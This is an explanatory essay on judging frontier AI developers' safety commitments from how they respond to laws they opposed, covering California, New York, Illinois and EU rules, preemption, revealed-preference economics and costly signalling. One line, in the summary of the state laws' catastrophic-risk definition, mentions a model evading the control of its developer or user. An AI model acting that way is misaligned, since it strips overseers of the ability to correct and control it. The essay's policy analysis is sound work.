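# Reading AI developers' safety commitments from how they respond to regulatory defeats

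## Regulatory defeats and the ways a company can respond

Many companies that develop advanced AI systems publish a safety framework, a document setting out how the company will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. These frameworks began as voluntary commitments. When the California Legislature made them compulsory for the largest developers in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it found that the major companies already had them but that not all reported enough to protect the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind that law, had been blunter a year earlier, after the governor vetoed his previous bill. In a statement from his office, he called the companies' commitments admirable but said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

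A promise that nobody can enforce is easy to make, so an outsider learns little from it about how a company ranks safety against revenue, speed or freedom from oversight. How the company responds when a government acts against its wishes may be better evidence. It can comply, go to court or spend money to get rid of the rule, and each of these requires it to give something up. This evidence still needs careful interpretation, since a company may fight a rule because the rule is bad or comply because complying is easy.

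A regulatory defeat is a law, court ruling, official demand or failed lobbying effort that leaves a company facing a rule or outcome it opposed. The same law can be a defeat for a company that lobbied against it and a success for a rival that asked for it, so anyone studying the aftermath first has to establish what each company wanted beforehand. This can be hard because companies often oppose bills through trade associations rather than under their own names.

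Defeats differ in how many companies they affect and how easily a company can undo them. An enacted law binds every company above its thresholds, so complying need not put one company behind its rivals, and it usually takes effect months after signature. A court ruling binds the parties to the case, often with a deadline and a right of appeal. A government demand goes to a single company and may stay private. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool, ahead of formal powers. Outsiders will mostly hear of the demands that such talks fail to settle, so the public record will overrepresent open conflict.

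A failed attempt to block rules often ends in a new law, but not always. A company that asks Congress to cancel state laws and fails has suffered a defeat even though no new rule exists. The margin of defeat also affects how a company is likely to respond. The Illinois House passed the state's AI safety bill by 110 votes to none and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A company that disliked the bill had little reason to expect the same legislature to repeal it, and more reason to turn to the courts or the federal government.

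### The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Three US states now regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The statutes address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical,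 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The table sets these three laws beside California's earlier, vetoed bill and the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 29 September 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train, and of some costly fine-tuned versions | Shutdown capability, written safety protocol, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of the cost of training compute; 30% for later violations | Never took effect |
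| California SB 53 (signed 29 September 2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Published framework, report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (amendments signed 27 March 2026) | Same thresholds as SB 53 | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus a filing with a state office | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
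| Illinois SB 315 (signed 6 July 2026) | Same thresholds as SB 53 | As New York, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers of such models; heavier duties for the most advanced | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content; for the most advanced, assessing and reducing systemic risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |

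SB 1047 would have limited what a company could do as well as what it had to disclose. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer could not begin training a model until it was able to shut the model down fully. It also could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or other conduct by a model, or comparably grave harms. The law firm Pillsbury reported the penalties in the table. The bill covered a newly trained model only if it cost more than $100 million, so the cap on the penalty for a first violation would have started at about $10 million and risen with the size of the training run.

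In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Exactly one year later he signed SB 53, which an analysis for the California State Assembly called much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

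SB 53 does not require shutdowns or ban the release of risky models. It requires each large developer to write and publish its own framework, and the developer can be penalized for failing to follow it. The state's attorney general can therefore enforce a stated commitment, meaning any public promise about safety, but the company decides its content. The prospect of enforcement probably gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

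New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul said it lacked "adequate specificity" and signed it that December on condition that it be changed. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the resulting amendments as aligning the act with California's law, SB 53. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties, which the trade publication PYMNTS had reported as $10 million and $30 million in the original. New York's law is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having grounds to reasonably believe that it occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and large developers must pay its costs and file statements naming their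 owners.

Illinois went further than the other two states, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its yearly independent audit as the significant step. Neither auditor nor developer may hold a financial interest in the other, payment may not depend on the findings, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. SB 1047 also included a yearly audit, so an observer can compare what a company said about outside audits in 2024 with what it said in 2026, when the surrounding bill was much milder.

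The European rules carry the largest fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the cap as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €10 billion in turnover risks a fine of €300 million, against $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which none of the three state laws allows. According to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*, every provider must produce technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission and manage systemic risks. Most of them have signed a voluntary code of practice for doing so, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*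 lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. These duties applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone. A company's conduct in that year is slightly better evidence of its willingness to comply than its conduct since, though every company knew that the fines were coming.

Much of what companies do under the American laws will not be public. Frameworks and model reports are published, but incident reports and assessments of risk from a company's internal use of its models are exempt from public-records requests. The states will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

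### Preemption

Preemption is when a higher government's law overrides state or local law. In the United States, federal law ranks above state law, and states can limit their cities. A preemptive law may set a floor, which lets lower governments keep or adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids stricter rules. The federal minimum wage is a floor because states may require more. SB 53 is a ceiling for California's cities and counties because it cancels any local rule adopted in 2025 or later that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois's SB 315 likewise reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

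When a company asks for "one national standard", it matters whether it wants a federal floor or a federal ceiling. A floor at the level of SB 53 would leave the Illinois audit in place, while a ceiling at the same level would abolish it. A ceiling with no federal duties beneath it would leave developers with neither the audit nor any federal duties. A company could mean any of these, so its position is unclear until it names the federal rules it would accept in exchange.

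No federal law had settled the matter when the states acted, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Such an order does not by itself cancel a state law.

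California and New York also let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has recognised as equivalent or stricter. Illinois allows this for its whole act, but only if the federal rules include comparable outside audits. A company whose real complaint is duplicated paperwork could ask Congress for such a standard without asking it to forbid anything.

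### Six responses and what they cost

While a bill is pending, a company can praise sensible regulation in general and hope that this bill fails, without ever having to show what it would give up. After a defeat, doing nothing leaves the rule in place, and outsiders can at least estimate what the company would give up with each possible response.

The company can comply, which takes staff time, requires disclosure and may delay a release. It can sue, which means paying lawyers and setting out its objections in public filings that others can later quote back to it. It can also leave, by withdrawing a product or moving its operations, and lose customers. The new state laws make leaving difficult. The RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so a company that moves its headquarters to another state is still covered unless it also stops offering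 the model to New Yorkers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will operate in all of them.

A company can also seek an override by asking a higher government to preempt the rule. This costs lobbying and campaign money, part of which disclosure laws make public, and if it succeeds, the company's competitors are freed from the rule too. Or the company can endorse a version of what it had opposed, which gives it influence over the wording but makes later opposition awkward. The sixth response, invoking national security, is mainly an argument that a company can use as part of any of the others. It might tell a court or a legislature that a safety rule would help foreign rivals, or tell a government that a demand for fewer safeguards would endanger the country. The statutes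 already leave some room for such claims. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect national security, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

A company can combine these responses, preparing to comply with a law while also suing over it and funding a campaign for preemption. A long delay before a law takes effect encourages this. The RAISE Act, for example, passed about eighteen months before its start date, and legislators rewrote the text in between. A single response is therefore a poor summary of a company's position.

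Two older classifications help to sort these responses. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members or customers of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. For a company facing a government, withdrawal is exit, while lawsuits, lobbying and endorsements are forms of voice. Hirschman also argued that the possibility of exit strengthens voice, which is why a company may talk about leaving a jurisdiction it has no intention of leaving.

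Christine Oliver, a scholar of organisations, set out a finer scale in *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991). Her five strategies, from most passive to most active, are acquiescence, compromise, avoidance, defiance and manipulation. A lawsuit counts as defiance and an override campaign as manipulation, in her neutral sense of trying to change the source of the pressure. Endorsing a rewritten bill could be compromise or manipulation, depending on who rewrote it. The word "comply" can blur two of these strategies, because avoidance includes concealing non-compliance behind a show of conformity, which can look the same as acquiescence from outside. Defiance includes ignoring a rule. A $1 million penalty would hardly prevent that, because it is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue even for the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large.

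## Inferring a company's priorities from its choices

People's statements about what they want are an unreliable guide to their preferences, and economists faced this problem with shoppers long before anyone had to judge AI developers. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from purchases alone. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. A shopper with stable tastes will not buy the second bundle on a day when the first is also affordable. Economists call this rule the weak axiom of revealed preference, and part of its appeal was that data could contradict it. A post from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Is the weak axiom of revealed preference falsifiable*, quotes the economist Andreu Mas-Colell, who credited Samuelson with the principle that a theory's basic axioms must be "refutable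 by observable data".

The weak axiom compares two bundles at a time, so it can miss a shopper who ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem deals with such cycles. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state the theorem in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. A set of purchases fits a buyer who maximises a continuous and increasing utility function (a score for each bundle that rises with the amount of each good) if and only if the purchases contain no cycle with a strict preference. Hal Varian restated this condition in 1982 in a form that is easy to compute and named it the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP.

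In symbols, let pₜ be the prices in year t and xₜ the bundle bought that year, so that pₜ·xₛ is what the bundle from year s would have cost at year t's prices. If pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ, the buyer could have afforded xₛ in year t and chose xₜ instead. Write xₜ R xₛ when one such choice, or a chain of them, leads from xₜ to xₛ. GARP is then the condition that

if xₜ R xₛ, then pₛ·xₛ ≤ pₛ·xₜ.

If past choices rank bundle A at least as high as bundle B, the buyer must never pick B when A is cheaper.

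Suppose an AI company divides a yearly budget of 10 between safety work and capability work, with its purchases written as (safety, capability). In year 1, a unit of safety work costs 1 and a unit of capability work costs 2. In year 2, the prices are reversed.

| | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | What the company buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, prices 1 and 2 | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| Year 2, prices 2 and 1 | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

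In year 1 the company could have bought (4, 2) and had 2 left over, so it must have preferred (2, 4). In year 2 it could have bought (2, 4) and had 2 left over, so it must have preferred (4, 2). No stable ranking fits both choices. Afriat also proposed measuring how bad such a violation is by how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears, which here is 20 percent. The company's choices are therefore consistent with fixed priorities if it wasted up to a fifth of its money.

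The company bought more safety work in the year when that work cost more. Its priorities may have changed, it may have found a new danger in its models, or a new law may have required the work. A test of the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) can detect the inconsistency but can't identify its cause.

An outsider learns even less when a company passes the test. A company that spends everything on capability work, buying (0, 5) in year 1 and (0, 10) in year 2, is consistent and passes. A growing budget also makes the test easier to pass. If a company can afford everything it could afford last year with money left over, then whatever it buys with its full budget this year was unaffordable last year, so the two years' choices can't contradict each other. AI developers have raised their spending so quickly that their yearly totals would rarely be able to show a contradiction.

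### Estimating trade-offs from many decisions

GARP tests whether any ranking fits a set of choices. Identifying the ranking usually takes many similar decisions and a statistical model, and the clearest studies of organisations concern public agencies. According to Econlib, an economics reference site, one of these studies began in 1965, when a graduate student at Berkeley asked the economist Daniel McFadden for help with data on where California's highway department had put its freeways. McFadden published the theory in 1975 as *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*. He aimed to use an organisation's decisions to infer a rule such that the organisation "behaves as if it were following this decision rule", whether or not any official had it in mind. In a second paper with the same title, McFadden (1976) applied the method to freeway routes. He tested what form of cost-benefit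 calculation the agency's choices implied, how it valued indirect costs and benefits, and whether political factors influenced it.

Choosing a route is an either-or decision, unlike choosing how much sugar to buy, so it needs a different kind of model. The one McFadden made standard, which he set out in a survey that McFadden (1976) titled *Quantal Choice Analysis*, gives each option a score made up of its measured features, each multiplied by a weight, plus a random part for everything the researcher cannot see. The organisation picks the option with the highest total. Under a particular assumption about the random part, the probability of picking option j is

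Pⱼ = exp(vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ),

where vⱼ is the measured part of the score and the sum runs over all the options. The researcher looks for the weights that best fit the actual choices, and the ratio of two weights is a trade-off. If each home demolished lowered a route's score by 0.02 and each extra $1 million of cost lowered it by 0.4, the agency would be acting as if sparing one home were worth $50,000. (These numbers are invented.)

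The results depend on how the researcher lists the options. McFadden's survey discusses adding a second bicycle, of another colour, to a choice between a pony and a bicycle. Under the formula, the new bicycle draws buyers from the pony and the first bicycle in equal proportion, but in practice it would draw them mostly from the first bicycle. Similarly, suing in its own name and suing through a trade association may be two versions of one option to a company, and a model that treats them as unrelated will overstate how likely the company is to sue.

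The fullest published example is *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, in which Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992) tested whether the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) weighed pesticides' risks against their benefits, as the law required. They collected 245 decisions, made between 1975 and 1989, on whether farmers could keep using one of 19 cancer-causing pesticides on a particular food crop. The EPA cancelled 96 of these uses. The researchers then fitted a probit model, which estimated the probability of cancellation from a weighted sum of factors, including cancer risks to consumers and to the workers who mixed or applied the pesticide, growers' losses in the first year after a ban, and comments from interest groups.

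The EPA weighed the risk to workers against the losses to growers. It was more likely to cancel a use when the risk to the workers applying the pesticide was higher, and each extra $1 million of losses to growers cut the probability of cancellation by about one percentage point. The EPA also responded to pressure. A comment from an environmental group made cancellation more likely, and its effect was about twice as large as the opposite effect of a comment from growers.

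Dividing the weight on cancer risk by the weight on growers' losses gives the dollar value the EPA implicitly put on preventing a case of cancer. In the model that included every factor, the weight on applicators' risk was 0.00067 for each lifetime cancer case per million people exposed, and the weight on growers' losses was −0.066 per $1 million. Cropper and colleagues assumed 10,000 exposed applicators, working 35 years each. Converting lifetime risk into cases per year gives 0.00067 × 35 × 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 2.345, and 2.345 / 0.066 is about 35.5. The EPA therefore acted as if preventing one case among applicators were worth about $35 million in 1986 dollars. The same calculation gave only $60,000 per case for consumers who ate traces of pesticide in food.

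The $35 million estimate has a standard error of $19.5 million, so the data are compatible with anything from about zero to more than $70 million. It also assumes 10,000 applicators, although the same paper puts the real number at a few dozen to a few thousand, depending on the crop. With 1,000 applicators, the implied price would be $355 million. The conclusion that the EPA weighed risks against costs is much safer than any particular price.

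Agencies can also carry out elaborate assessments and then give them little weight. Fridstrom and Elvik (1997), in *The Barely Revealed Preference behind Road Investment Priorities*, studied how Norwegian road officials ranked competing projects and found that costs and benefits had a statistically significant but marginal influence. Fridstrøm (2012), in *Is benefit-cost analysis to blame for bad Norwegian roads?*, estimated that if an official was undecided between two projects, doubling the benefits of one raised its chance of being preferred from 50 to 52.4 percent, and doubling its cost lowered the chance to 44.9 percent. One politician admitted that when an analysis did not support their view, "it does not bother me very much". An AI company could likewise carry out the assessments in its safety framework and give them little weight. Evidence of this would come from occasions when the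 company's risk assessment conflicted with its commercial interest.

Outsiders also need to know what an organisation turned down. Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023), in *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, compared the planned route of California's high-speed railway with alternative designs and inferred that the planners valued political support highly. They could construct the alternatives because the geography and the votes were public. The options an AI company rejects, such as an earlier release or a cheaper set of tests, are mostly known only inside the company, and it makes few decisions on that scale. With so few, outsiders can't estimate how much weight the company gives each priority, though they may be able to set bounds on it.

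### Bounding the value of safety from a costly delay

Suppose a developer postpones a release by eight weeks to fix a safety problem and loses $30 million of profit a week. The delay costs it C = $240 million. If the company chose freely and knew the cost, it must have expected at least that much in return. Part of the return is S, the amount it would pay for the reduction in risk even if it gained nothing by it. The rest is B, which covers every other benefit: legal, reputational and commercial. Since S + B ≥ C,

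S ≥ C − B.

Suppose the company believes the delay will cut the chance of a major accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and that an accident would cost it $10 billion in lawsuits and lost business. The delay then saves it an expected $50 million. It also expects to gain $80 million from selling a more reliable product and $60 million from a better reputation with customers, staff and officials. B is therefore $190 million, so S is at least $50 million. Dividing S by the half-point reduction in risk shows that the company acted as if preventing the accident were worth at least $10 billion on top of its own losses. Without subtracting B, the figure would be $48 billion.

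A refusal sets an upper bound on the value the company places on preventing an accident. If the company turned down four more weeks that would have cost $120 million, cut the chance of an accident from 0.5 to 0.25 percent, and brought $60 million of other benefits, then S for those weeks was at most the remaining $60 million, or $24 billion per accident prevented. Together, the two decisions imply a value between $10 billion and $24 billion, assuming it was the same for both.

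When B is as large as C, the lower bound is zero, and the delay is evidence of neither concern for safety nor indifference to it. A company that cares a great deal about safety will often be in this position, because safer products frequently sell better.

Both C and B are hard to estimate from outside. A developer that was waiting for chips, or whose model was not finished, gave up little by "delaying". Reputation is the most difficult benefit to account for, because a company that only wants to look careful may also find a delay worthwhile. The theory of costly signals addresses this problem. The relevant estimates of all these quantities are the ones the company had when it decided. Cropper and colleagues used the EPA's published risk figures, even where a better measure existed in theory, because officials had those figures when they made their decisions.

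### Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices alone cannot reveal preferences, because people choose according to what they believe their options are. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, so we can't conclude that he preferred death to a life with her.

The delay example has the same weakness. If the company had believed that eight weeks would cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point, the expected savings would have been $100 million instead of $50 million, B would have equalled C, and the lower bound would have been zero. More generally, S is the value the company puts on preventing an accident multiplied by the reduction in risk it expects, so $50 billion and a reduction of 0.1 points give the same S as $5 billion and a reduction of one point. The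 EPA's two prices may differ for this reason. Cropper and colleagues suggest that officials may have discounted the estimates of consumers' risk, which assumed that every acre was treated and that food carried the maximum legal residue. If officials thought the true risk was far lower, they could have valued consumers' lives as highly as applicators' and still made the same decisions.

Amartya Sen raised a related difficulty in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Two prisoners who stay silent because of a moral code behave exactly as if they had different preferences about the outcome. Similarly, some companies obey every law as a matter of policy, so their compliance with a safety law may reveal nothing about how much they value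 safety.

The usual reply is to look for separate evidence of what the company believes. Companies record their risk estimates in model reports, internal documents and insurance applications. An outsider can also compare two decisions made within weeks of each other on the same evidence, as in the example of the delay and the refusal to extend it. This helps, but it does not remove the difficulty, because a company's interests affect its beliefs. Managers who want to release a model have a reason to conclude that its risks are small, and they may sincerely believe it. Whether the company underrates a danger or does not care about it may not matter much for predicting what it will do, but it matters a lot for deciding how to respond. Better evidence might change the company's mind if it underrates the danger, but would be useless if it does not care.

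### Companies contain people who disagree

Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), described companies as coalitions whose members want different things and often deal with their conflicts by attending to one goal at a time. Such a company may have no stable ranking of its options. For example, three directors might have to choose between releasing a model, delaying it and cancelling it. The first ranks the options in that order. The second ranks delaying first, then cancelling, then releasing. The third ranks cancelling first, then releasing, then delaying. By two votes to one, the board prefers releasing to delaying, delaying to cancelling, and cancelling to releasing, so it has no consistent ranking even though each director does.

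Organisations can choose consistently enough for outsiders to infer their priorities. Chang and Turnbull (2002), in *Bureaucratic Behavior in the Local Public Sector*, applied revealed preference theory to local government departments and found that they behaved as if they valued larger staffs and more public spending. A department can behave this way even if some of its officials do not want those things. Similarly, an outsider can predict what a company will do from the preferences of whoever usually wins its internal arguments.

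The objection does limit which choices one can combine. A change of chief executive, controlling investor or board may put a different coalition in charge, so earlier choices are weaker evidence of the company's priorities afterwards. Within a company, decisions by the people who control the money and the release dates count for more. A safety team can write an excellent framework while the policy team lobbies against making it law. When a senior executive has to choose between them, that choice shows which team speaks for the company.

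### Whether competition leaves room for preferences

Some critics think it is a waste of time to try to infer a company's priorities, because competition already determines them. Training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of computing power, and most of the money for it comes from investors and technology companies that expect a return. A developer that gives up revenue for safety will raise less money, buy fewer chips and fall behind. The developers left at the frontier will therefore act like profit-maximisers, whatever their founders believe. OpenAI's history gives this argument some support. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor.

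Selection of this kind is real but probably too loose to support the argument. The economist Armen Alchian pointed out in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that markets select companies that make a profit, not necessarily those that make the largest possible profit. Companies also usually have some slack in markets with few competitors and very high entry costs, such as frontier AI. Even a company losing money can act on its preferences for as long as its investors allow. Outsiders don't know how much freedom this leaves, and it may shrink quickly when capital becomes scarce.

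The argument explains why a company would not slow down alone much better than it explains why a company would oppose a rule that slows all its rivals equally, since that rule removes the disadvantage. A developer that says it would do more if its competitors had to do the same can back up that claim by supporting such a rule. It might refuse for innocent reasons, for example because the rule doesn't reach foreign rivals or is badly designed. Support doesn't prove concern for safety either, because a profit-maximiser would also back a rule that costs its rivals more than itself.

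### What a change in law identifies

A company's decision at any one time reflects a mix of concern for safety (S), other benefits to the company (B) and fear of penalties. A change in law alters the penalties and, ideally, leaves the rest roughly unchanged. Before the law, the company takes a precaution with cost C if S + B ≥ C, where B now excludes penalties under that law. Afterwards, it does so if S + B + L ≥ C, where L is the penalty it expects to avoid by complying.

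A company that was already taking the precaution has shown that S + B is at least C, and its later compliance adds no further evidence. A company that starts only when the law requires it has shown that S + B is between C − L and C. Suppose that publishing a report on each new model costs $3 million, and that the only consequence of not publishing is a guaranteed fine of $1 million, the maximum for a violation under California's SB 53. A company that starts publishing because of the law must already have valued publishing at between $2 million and $3 million, so it was close to doing it anyway. If the fine is not the only consequence, the company may instead have feared something worse, such as a reputation for breaking the law. Someone who knew only that the company publishes today could not distinguish it from one that would publish without any penalty.

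Removing a requirement can be even more informative. If Congress cancelled Illinois's requirement for a yearly outside audit and a developer kept paying for one, fear of the Illinois penalty could no longer explain the choice. Habit might still explain it for a year or two, because the next audit costs less than the first once a company has hired auditors and organised its records.

Other things change at the same time as the law, including models' abilities and public opinion, and comparing companies helps to separate their effects from the law's. A developer with revenue just under $500 million is exempt from SB 53's heavier duties but faces much the same technology and public, so its conduct suggests what a larger developer might have done without those duties. But there are so few frontier developers that one unusual company can skew the comparison. Companies also start adjusting when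 a law looks likely to pass, so the baseline period has to end well before the law takes effect.

Companies also help write the laws that govern them, and a law that mostly makes their existing practices mandatory, as SB 53's framework requirement does, barely changes the trade-offs they face. A rule that a company fought and failed to stop is more likely to require something the company would not have chosen to do, so the company's response reveals more about its priorities.

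## When an action separates sincere companies from imitators

Companies know that outsiders watch how they respond to a defeat, and some of what they do is for show. Suppose every company is either sincere, meaning it would give up profit for safety, or an imitator, which only wants people to think it would. Most real companies fall in between, but these two types are enough to work out which actions are evidence of sincerity.

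### What statements alone can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. In equilibrium, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and the ranges can be narrower when the two sides want similar outcomes.

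For example, let a model's risk be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. A regulator wants its rules to be exactly as strict as the risk, the company wants them d less strict, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wants. The company reports "low" when the risk is below some cut-off x and "high" otherwise. The regulator's best response is a strictness of x/2 after "low" and (1 + x)/2 after "high". When the risk is exactly x, the company must be indifferent between the two reports, so the strictness it wants lies halfway between those responses:

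x − d = (2x + 1)/4, which gives x = 1/2 + 2d.

With d = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.7, so the company reports "low" for some fairly risky models, but the regulator still learns something. Once d reaches 0.25, the cut-off is 1 and the company always reports "low".

Statements about a company's own motives are even less informative, because imitators also want to seem sincere. If saying "safety comes first" made regulators more lenient, imitators would say it as readily as anyone, and regulators would have no reason to listen. Game theorists call this babbling. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare show that cheap talk achieves no more than babbling when the two sides' interests are directly opposed. An admission against interest, such as a warning that a new model could help someone build a weapon, is more believable, although it also advertises the model's capabilities.

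The law can penalize some lies. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can stay silent but cannot lie. SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk moves those statements some way towards verifiable disclosure. The ban hardly affects a general claim to care about safety, because a court would struggle to find such a claim false.

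### The separating condition

An action can separate sincere companies from imitators when words cannot, if it costs the imitators more. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard example. Some job applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. An amount y of education costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else, meeting the requirement raises an applicant's pay by 1. The less productive applicants will not meet it if y* is more than 1, and the more productive ones will if y*/2 is less than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, even if the education teaches them nothing useful. If education cost everyone the same, all the applicants would make the same choice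 and the employer still could not tell them apart.

The same reasoning applies to companies. Let b be what a company gains if outsiders believe it is sincere, cₛ the net cost of an action to a sincere company, and cᵢ its net cost to an imitator. A sincere company acts if b − cₛ is at least zero, and an imitator holds back if b − cᵢ is below zero. The action therefore separates them when

cₛ ≤ b < cᵢ.

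The costs differ because a sincere company values the extra safety for its own sake. Leaving reputation aside, the eight-week delay from the previous section has a net cost of $110 million for an imitator and $110 million minus S for a sincere company, where S is the value it puts on the lower risk itself. If a reputation for sincerity is worth $60 million, the imitator will not delay, and a sincere company will delay as long as S is at least $50 million. But if the company is about to raise money from investors who care about its reputation, and that reputation is worth $150 million, the imitator will delay too, so the delay will not be evidence of sincerity even though it costs just as much.

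The condition also shows why inaction can mislead. A company with S of $30 million cares somewhat about safety, but it still would not delay with $60 million of reputation at stake. An observer who concluded from this that the company was an imitator would be wrong.

For a frontier developer, b may be enormous. Patell and Guest (2026) discuss this problem for states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They note that an aggressive state might accept large losses now to exploit its advantage later. Likewise, a developer that expects to dominate a market worth trillions of dollars could treat a few hundred million as a reasonable price for being left alone by regulators. Patell and Guest add that a sender's intentions can change as its power grows, so even an honest signal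 may not stay accurate. Costs that grow with the company are therefore more useful. The EU's maximum fine does, but California's does not.

Imitation is also getting easier, at least where the signal is a document. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models senders who prove their quality by producing good work. Without AI, the work has to be so good that the effort of matching it would cancel out a low-quality sender's gain. AI help can shrink the high-quality sender's advantage in producing good work so much that both kinds of sender produce the same work, which economists call pooling. A long, careful safety framework once took skilled staff months to write. A developer's own models can now draft much of it, so its length and polish are weak evidence of the company's sincerity.

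How hard a signal is to fake matters, as well as how much a company gives up to send it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) compares gazelles with poisonous frogs. Only an agile gazelle can jump high in front of a predator, but harmless frogs can copy a poisonous frog's bright colours. A framework is more like the colours, while test results that outsiders can reproduce on the released model are more like the jump, because a company that skipped the tests would probably report the wrong results.

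### Four ways to make a signal costly

Political scientists who study threats and promises between states long recognised two kinds of costly signal. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek argued that there are four, which differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

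| | Sender pays now | Sender pays later |
|---|---|---|
| Cost does not depend on what it does next | Sunk costs | Instalment costs |
| Cost depends on what it does next | Reducible costs | Tying hands |

A company commits itself by making a public promise that would be damaging to break. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had pledged to hold back models that it could not make safe enough. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, the company rewrote its pledge in 2026 and said it would race its rivals rather than delay risky AI. Anthropic may have meant the original promise and given it up because competitors did not follow. But an imitator would have made the same promise if it expected to be able to rewrite it later.

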